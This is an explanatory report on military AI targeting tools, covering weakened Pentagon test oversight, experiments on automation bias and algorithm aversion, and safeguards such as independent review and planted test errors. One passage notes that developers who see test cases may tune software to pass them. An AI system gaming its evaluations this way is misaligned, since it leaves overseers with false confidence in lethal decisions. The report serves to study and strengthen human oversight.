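But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". According to a letter from members of Congress that draws on the audit, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Staff also lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months when the contractor left, and they now have less secure space for classified work. The members complain that by May 2026 the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts.

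Systems that the Pentagon buys through its faster procedures are the most likely to go without independent testing. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the Pentagon's testing office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services would use the faster route to avoid legally required tests.

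There is strong evidence that oversight has weakened, but it is less clear how much harm will follow. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. This is plausible, but GAO's audit covers staff, workload and access, and doesn't identify a system that failed because of the cuts. GAO also found that several factors contributed to the shorter oversight list. An inspector should check whether the list includes decision-support software at all, since many officials wouldn't class it as a weapon.

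### Software that changes every week

Maven went through 62 rounds of changes in ten months while it was in use in Europe, or about one every five days. A test office that takes a month to evaluate one version would finish several versions behind. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing of AI has become difficult and that the tools for it are "still emerging".

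Frequent changes can improve a system quickly. The XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the software was central to the corps' targeting. Soldiers tried successive versions in live-fire exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) presents this cooperation between soldiers and technology companies as a success. But the companies that build a product and the soldiers who want it are not the best judges of whether it is ready.

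An update can also make a system worse at one task while improving its average performance. Suppose 90 per cent of the test images show clear weather and 10 per cent show snow. A new version raises accuracy in clear weather from 87 to 91 per cent but lowers it in snow from 70 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 85 to 87 per cent, but a unit operating in snow gets a much worse detector.

Testers can catch this by running every new version on the same set of labelled cases and reporting the results separately by terrain, weather and type of target. An independent team should regularly add recent local examples to the set and keep it secret, because developers who can see the cases may tune the software to pass. The force can then run the new version alongside the old one for a few days, without showing users its output, and have analysts examine the cases where the two versions' results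 differ. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend evaluation support teams at the combatant commands, which could do this work close to the users.

Trials with people take too long to repeat every week. A force could hold them at fixed intervals and whenever a change affects what users see or the kinds of mistakes the software makes. For example, a new language model would require another trial, but a faster map probably wouldn't. GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies did not consistently follow leading practices for rapid, repeated testing, such as involving testers early. According to the letter from Warren's office, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

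## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the system was in a semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, so a person had confirmed the attack on the wrong target.

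The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988 when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

It's less clear why the *Vincennes* crew went wrong. The 2024 paper says that they did not seem to recognise the correct information, while *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that they rejected it, which would be algorithm aversion. But if the crew misread the display under stress, more trust in AEGIS might not have helped, because they would have believed they were reporting what it showed.

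The two systems work in similar ways, but the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because operators have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics also blamed training that relied on "rote drills". The Navy had several sailors identify each radar track, and a training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. The manual dates from 1991, so it doesn't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. Still, the contrast suggests that people's reliance on a system depends on their orders and training as well as their psychology.

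### Three kinds of error

Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the Patriot operators did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not alert them. For example, if targeting software doesn't flag the clinic next to a warehouse, an analyst who relies on the software may never look for one. Under-reliance leads to a third kind of error, in which a person rejects correct advice.

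In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The other instruments were always right, so the students could have caught every mistake the aid made. Students with the aid made both errors of over-reliance. They missed events that it did not report, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the instruments. Students without the aid did better, so people can monitor less well with a good but imperfect aid than with none.

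Most later experiments on military tasks measure only what people do with advice they receive. Participants give an answer, see the advice and decide whether to change their answer. If a task has only two possible answers, such as "friendly" and "enemy", the results fall into four groups.

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Error of commission |
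| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct use |
| Right | Right | Agreement, nothing to reject | Does not arise |
| Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake, nothing to reject | Does not arise |

Only the first two rows show how a person responds to disagreement. To find the rate of commission errors, a tester should divide the number of switches in the first row by the total number of cases in that row. The under-reliance rate is the number of refusals in the second row divided by that row's total. Published rates often divide by larger totals, which can make people look more or less reliant than they are.

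### Reliance and knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden.

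After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and participants could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch to its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. In their statistical model, the chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

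The fall at the top is less certain than the rise. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The 16 per cent figure therefore depends on a small number of people and on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted. The unadjusted switching rates followed a similar pattern, so the curve is probably not just a product of the model.

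Some of the advice was right, so switching to it was not necessarily automation bias. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is a better sign of good judgement. Among participants who had done badly during practice, this share rose from around 50 per cent for those who knew least about AI to nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them choose which advice to follow, as well as changing how much they followed.

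Confidence also affected how often participants switched to the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as well tested had a clear effect only on people who already trusted AI more than average. If a commander gives staff a good test report, it may therefore have little effect on those who distrust AI in general.

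### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets (future Army officers) at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

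| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
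| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose the AI gives advice in 100 rounds and is wrong in 50, and cadets follow the wrong advice 4 times. That is 4 per cent of all rounds but 8 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice. The second pair is also adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

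The adjusted rates better measure how often people follow wrong advice, but they are probably still too low. They appear to include rounds in which the participant had already given the AI's wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

A similar problem makes the figures for rejecting correct advice hard to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues (2026) conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that cadets were as averse to algorithms as civilians. Neither conclusion is safe without a count of the rounds in which people began with a wrong answer and kept it despite correct advice. They acknowledge that their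 measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### Did military training make the difference?

The cadets were better at the task than the civilians, who averaged 52 per cent in the practice rounds, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to that of a well-tested adviser, so some of the civilians who followed wrong advice may have been making a sensible choice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, those scores came from five rounds with no time limit, so they only roughly measure how confident participants felt when they had seven seconds to answer.

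Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI may explain the result. The cadets knew more about AI, scoring 0.53 on the knowledge index compared with 0.27 for the civilians. More cadets also disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas agreement among civilians exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

However, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether a person was a cadet. The difference might come instead from West Point's selective admissions, from how seriously cadets take a military task, or from who volunteered. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers accept that they cannot definitively show that training caused the difference. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to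 better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because nobody tested the same cadets before and after a course.

Cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to the cadets. (A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

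The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with the system's accuracy. That would be right if the description were true, but they assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is reasonable if the force checks such claims. If a supplier exaggerates its test results, the same habit would lead officers to follow a bad system more often.

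### Israeli personnel and high civilian harm

The largest military experiments point towards under-reliance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Participants received intelligence from either the software or human officers and decided whether to approve strikes.

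*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI. The preference was stronger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information about the intelligence removed this difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but describes this as a single study with clear limits.

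The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. Shereshevsky is right that legal and ethical writers often assume this without testing it, and few other studies have shown a realistic targeting display to so many military personnel. The size of the gap in approvals matters a great deal to a commander, but neither Shereshevsky's essay nor the study's abstract gives it. A gap of 2 percentage points would have few practical consequences, while one of 30 points might make the software almost useless for some strikes.

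The experiments also compare trust in AI with trust in people, which doesn't show whether participants trusted either source the right amount. Suppose software and human analysts each recommend 100 targets and are each wrong about 30, and officers approve 90 of the analysts' recommendations and 80 of the software's. The officers are averse to the software compared with the analysts, but they still rely on both too much. Only 70 of each source's recommendations were right, so the officers must have approved at least 20 wrong ones from the analysts and 10 from the software.

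A preference for human analysts could be well calibrated if the analysts are more accurate. To show under-reliance, a tester would need to know which recommended targets were genuine and count how often participants rejected those.

For the same reason, explanations that remove the gap may or may not improve decisions. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. A reader commented below it that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. An officer can use genuine sources to find a mistake, but fabricated ones would only make a wrong target more convincing. The useful test is whether explanations raise approvals of genuine targets more than approvals of false ones.

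According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Two officers who trust the software equally could therefore decide differently on the same recommendation.

Simulations can reflect how people behave in the field more closely than surveys can. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that monitored what participants did when they had to decide whether to shoot in realistic simulations. But the researchers deliberately kept the choice simple, so the project is a less direct guide to how officers weigh the evidence about a building and the civilians near it.

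### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets have little authority over how a force uses AI, so it helps to know what more senior officers think. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like them.

Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had and how many civilians died. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so Lushenko could estimate each one's effect by comparing average ratings with and without it.

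On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and protecting forces (0.66) than for carrying out strikes. Human oversight and international regulation increased their trust. These preferences are sensible, but the effects are modest. The 0.11 increase from moderate to maximum precision is less than half of one step on the five-point scale.

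The ratings don't measure how the officers would use advice. An officer who says they distrust a system can still approve its targets when tired, and one who says they trust it can still reject a correct warning. The descriptions also included how many civilians died and how much the technology contributed to the mission, which nobody knows when deciding whether to approve a strike. Lushenko applies the findings to strategic decisions in the journal article and to working with machines on the battlefield in an essay for the Modern War Institute. The scenario fits the second use better because it describes an army already fighting with the technology.

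### What the experiments leave out

None of the experiments on Americans or Israelis measured errors of omission. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice gave only one answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the absence of AI advice made them less careful. This is a serious gap because targeting software can endanger civilians by failing to show something, such as a school in a building it has labelled as a barracks.

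A total score can hide errors of omission. Suppose a set of images contains 100 enemy vehicles, and analysts working alone find 80. Software marks 70 of the vehicles, and analysts who use it accept all 70 but find only 9 of the other 30, for a total of 79. If those 30 vehicles were no harder to see than the rest, analysts working alone would have found about 24 of them. A tester would notice this problem only by separately scoring the vehicles the software missed.

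The aircraft experiments may also understate errors of commission, because the advice was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues (2026) cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right 50 times in a row has less reason to check the next target, so the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent shouldn't be used to predict how often officers would follow rare wrong advice.

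Participants also had a light workload. The cadets' survey had ten main rounds and took a median of 12 minutes, whereas US forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign (Georgia Tech, 2026). Fatigue and workload could explain why experiments find aversion while journalists describe hurried approvals in Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, attributes those approvals to a probable mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tiredness. An experiment without that pressure and tiredness can test only part of this explanation.

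The effect of real stakes is harder to predict. An officer who might kill a family could be more careful than somebody filling in a survey. But an officer who refuses a strike might also let an enemy escape or anger a superior, and a survey participant faces neither risk. Researchers could therefore find more aversion among survey participants than among officers in an operations room.

Rank may have a similar effect. Each participant decided alone, with no superior who had already endorsed the software and no junior analyst who might be afraid to object. The Army's default setting for Patriot shows why this matters. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an operator's bias. They suggest a laboratory experiment in which researchers order some teams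 to follow the software by default and compare their mistakes with those of other teams.

Finally, the comparison between cadets and civilians mixes the effects of military background, country and year. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and because most people still know little about AI.

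The first reason is sound for the task but not for trust in the adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies that reliance changes as people learn about AI, so civilians surveyed in 2025 might have followed wrong advice either more or less often than those surveyed in 2022, depending on how much they had learned. Testing American students and cadets in the same month would remove the differences in year and country. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would also need to randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course first.

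## Designing displays, training and procedures that keep people checking

A remedy for over-reliance can make under-reliance worse. If a display warned against every recommendation, officers would follow wrong advice less often, but they would also ignore a correct alert about a clinic. A good remedy helps people reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

Few military trials have tested the remedies, so most of the evidence comes from medicine. Doctors who read scans do much the same work as image analysts, but no enemy is trying to deceive them, and they can often find out later whether they were right.

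### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

An analyst can examine the evidence and record an answer before the software shows its recommendation. The aim is to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 per cent got this case right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. But when the people who had judged first then had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, only 43 per cent were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34 per cent at the same step.

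Professionals seem to hold more firmly to their first answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they changed it only about 5 per cent of the time when the two disagreed. On findings that experts usually agree about, these eight were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the radiologists who saw its answer from the start. When the AI was right, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the others.

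On those figures, judging first gains 4 points when the advice is wrong and loses 2 when it is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold is very rough because there were only 19 participants, but judging first does seem to help less as the software gets better. In a trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025, *From Tool to Teammate*) found no significant difference between those who saw the AI's opinion first, who scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first, who scored 82 per cent. Doctors without AI scored 75 per cent.

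Answering first takes little extra time. Fogliato and colleagues found almost no increase, and the doctors who answered first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted 10 or 11 minutes.

A stronger reason to record the first answer is that an inspector needs it to tell whether an analyst agreed with the software or gave way to it. Once the right answers are known, the inspector can also use it to calculate the rates of commission errors and under-reliance. However, analysts mustn't be able to guess the recommendation before they answer. If they receive only sites that the software has flagged, they already know what it recommends, so the queue needs some unflagged sites as well.

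### Showing uncertainty and the age of sources

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group of doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not see this information (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

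The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, but the traffic light probably did more, because a general figure doesn't show users which cases to check. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after a general warning that the system was unreliable.

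The traffic light was based on ratings by three other language models, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. A targeting display also needs information from outside the model. It could show, next to "barracks, 92 per cent", that a person last confirmed the building's use in 2016. No trial appears to have measured the effect of showing a source's age, but the date takes only seconds to read.

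The display should also show how accurate the system has been. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials don't see the 18 per cent figure when they use the system.

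Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues (2024) report that a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening. If a target database puts a warning on every old entry and most entries are old, officers will learn to click past the warning. It would be safer to block approval of the oldest entries until somebody has looked at each building again.

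### Explanations that inform or persuade

An explanation is useful if a reviewer can use it to find a mistake. "Six military trucks in the courtyard on 3 May" is useful if the image is attached, because the reviewer can count the trucks. "Activity consistent with a headquarters" gives the reviewer nothing to check, even though it sounds like a reason. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

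*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports the most favourable result. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A diagnosis without reasoning raised it by 5 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

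However, GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the format of its answer. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65 per cent. Some of the radiologists' improvement may therefore have come from more accurate advice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to attach different explanations to the same diagnosis.

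Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the model seems to add little. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding highlighting raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. An analyst who sees a courtyard wall highlighted learns that the wall affected the result, but not whether the building is a barracks.

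Another approach is to make reviewers write down why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance more than explanations do, but that people find the most effective versions frustrating. However, *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures of this general kind failed to reduce bias. Busy officers might also meet the requirement by pasting the same sentence into every file.

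### A second reviewer who is independent

A second reviewer adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first, and independence is easy to lose. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the doctors had pasted that answer in with the case. The researchers found signs that the doctor's answer had still influenced the AI's. People would probably find the same instruction just as hard to follow. A second reviewer should therefore work from the original images and reports, without seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's answer.

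This remedy takes the most time, because it roughly doubles the time spent on review. A force could reserve it for targets near civilians and for cases in which the first reviewer disagrees with the software. Disagreement should trigger the second review automatically, because the radiologists who judged first were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A random sample of the remaining cases should also get a second review, since the first reviewer and the software will agree when they make the same mistake.

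### A controller that chooses what people check

Satellites and detection software could quickly produce thousands of possible targets, far more than analysts can examine. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose software that sets how much human checking each target gets. The paper was written at the US Army War College and is in West Point's research repository.

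The controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100, the AI's confidence in its detection and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. With maximum checking, a person must verify every step. With moderate checking, a person inspects the detection or the risk assessment only if it falls short of a strict threshold. With minimum checking, software finds the target, chooses a weapon and assesses the danger to civilians and friendly troops without human verification. In all cases, a person makes the final decision to fire.

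The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller scores minimum checking as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and takes the weighted average of the four rules' results.

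In this hypothetical example, those numbers apply when a detector labels a machine beside a farm as a rocket launcher. The paper assigns moderate checking to the first rule below, but the outputs of the other three rules are assumptions.

| AI confidence | Risk tolerance | Weight | Checking required | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.125 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | Minimum (0) | 0 |
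| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | Maximum (1) | 0.25 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | Moderate (0.5) | 0.125 |

The total is 0.5, and any total from 0.25 to 0.75 means moderate checking. The result would be the same under any rules in which lower confidence or lower tolerance never reduces checking. A confidence of 66 would probably fall below the strict threshold, so an analyst looks at the image, recognises an irrigation machine and removes it from the list.

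Suppose the detector is just as wrong but reports a confidence of 97, which counts entirely as high. Only the second and fourth rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5, and the total falls to 0.25. This is the lowest score that still counts as moderate, and a slightly higher risk tolerance would reduce checking to the minimum. Either way, no analyst has to look at the image, because 97 passes the threshold. If the software also rates the danger to civilians as low, the first person to consider the target is the officer who approves the strike, and that officer may assume someone has already checked it.

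Such errors are quite likely in unfamiliar conditions. The detector's scores add up to 1 across the categories it has learned, so a machine unlike anything in its training data can still get a high score as a launcher. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that detectors make mistakes on unfamiliar images and want analysts to spot-check the raw images for targets the AI has missed. But neither of the controller's two inputs measures how unfamiliar an image is.

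The basic idea has some support. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that, in checking chest X-rays for a severe lung condition, letting the AI read them first and pass the uncertain ones to doctors was more accurate than using either alone. This works only when the AI's low confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

The design allows for more inputs, so engineers could add the age of the evidence and how closely the place resembles those in the training data. The controller should also send analysts a random sample of high-confidence detections. If 30 of 1,000 such detections are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one or two of the errors on average. Checking that sample would protect few individual targets, but a month of daily samples would give a fair estimate of the error rate.

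Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a later version could learn from how often people correct its decisions. This would be risky because, if tired officers approved everything, the controller would treat the lack of corrections as success and learn to require even less checking. The proposal is untested, so nobody knows how much time it would save or how many mistakes it would let through.

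### Planted errors that measure vigilance

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after their hospitals introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists disagreed with nearly 30 per cent of the clots it reported at first, but with only about 13 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking carefully. A supervisor could find out by planting some wrong reports and counting how many the radiologists caught.

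*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

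A targeting cell could do the same with old cases where investigators have established the right answer. These cases belong in a practice queue with no connection to weapons, because a planted error in the live queue could lead to a real strike. One practice case for every 50 real ones would add about 2 per cent to the workload.

Individual scores are unreliable when each officer sees only a few planted errors. An officer who catches 8 of 10 might have a true detection rate from 44 to 97 per cent. If the whole cell catches 80 of 100, the range is 71 to 87 per cent, which is precise enough to act on.

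Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are used to measure. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their standards when a list contains an unusually high share of cancers. The cell should therefore also count the sound recommendations that officers reject.

### Training on known failures

General courses on AI are not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. After adjustment, doctors given AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free advice. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average drop on them was about 28 points.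 The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The West Point cadets' better results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't prove one.

More specific training would show analysts real mistakes this tool has made, such as labelling walled clinics as barracks, and then test them on new ones. It would take hours rather than weeks, but every major update could make it obsolete. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max without properly explaining it to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues note that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

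CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to pass on new information and report incidents. These measures resemble safety programmes that the armed services already run, but no trial has shown that they reduce wrong approvals. They should at least prevent an analyst from using a new version of the system without knowing what has changed.

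### Loss of skill

Analysts who stop searching images themselves may lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong. After the Air France crash, critics worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying in difficult conditions. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) reviewed a related problem in medicine, where AI can erode the skills of experienced staff and deprive new staff of the practice they need to develop those skills.

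The second effect could take longer to notice, because a targeting cell may work well for years with senior analysts who learned the job before the software arrived. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, so a force that stops producing experienced analysts may lose its best protection against the software's mistakes.

*The deskilling effect*, a web page on clinical competence, summarises a recommendation to monitor how well clinicians perform with the AI switched off. A targeting cell could test its analysts without the tool once a month and have new analysts work without it at first. The work would be slower, but the cell would be better prepared if the enemy jammed the network. Falling test scores would be an early sign of lost skill.

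### Who sets the level of reliance

Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can build over-reliance into their rules and training, as the Army did with Patriot. In an extreme case, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system, despite substantial evidence that the system was making errors. The sub-postmasters could not have solved this by being more vigilant, because the people with authority believed the software.

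Individuals still matter, as the differences between experienced and inexperienced radiologists show. But the organisation chooses who reviews targets, how many they review and what happens to them if they refuse one, so it influences reliance on the system more than any single officer does. Even so, the *Vincennes* shows that an organisation that favours human judgement can't prevent every mistake.

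Protection for reviewers who refuse to approve a strike is the least tested of the remedies. A workable rule would let any reviewer stop a strike without a superior's permission. A commander could overrule the refusal only by signing a written reason that cites evidence, and refusals could not count against anyone in appraisals. Resolving a refusal might take hours, however, and the target might escape in the meantime. Some officers might also refuse difficult cases to avoid blame. The cell should therefore review a sample of refusals as well as approvals, and treat a run of refusals as a possible sign of a software fault.

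### A procedure for a targeting cell

This procedure is for planned targets and combines the best-supported remedies. Nobody has tested the whole combination, so a force should try it in an exercise first.

**Before each shift**

1. The responsible AI officer gives reviewers a one-page list of the tool's known failures and recent changes. Only people who have passed a test on the current version may review targets.

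**For each target**

2. The first reviewer examines the original images and reports with the software's label, rank and score hidden. They record what the place is, who is likely to be there and how sure they are. The queue includes sites that the software did not flag.
3. The display then shows the recommendation, the tool's measured accuracy in similar conditions, and the source and last observation date of each important fact. It blocks approval if the evidence is older than the commander's limit.
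4. The reviewer opens the source for each fact that the recommendation depends on, and records a final answer and the reason for any change.
5. A second reviewer repeats step 2 without seeing the first reviewer's answer. This applies to every target near civilians, every disagreement with the software and a random tenth of the rest.
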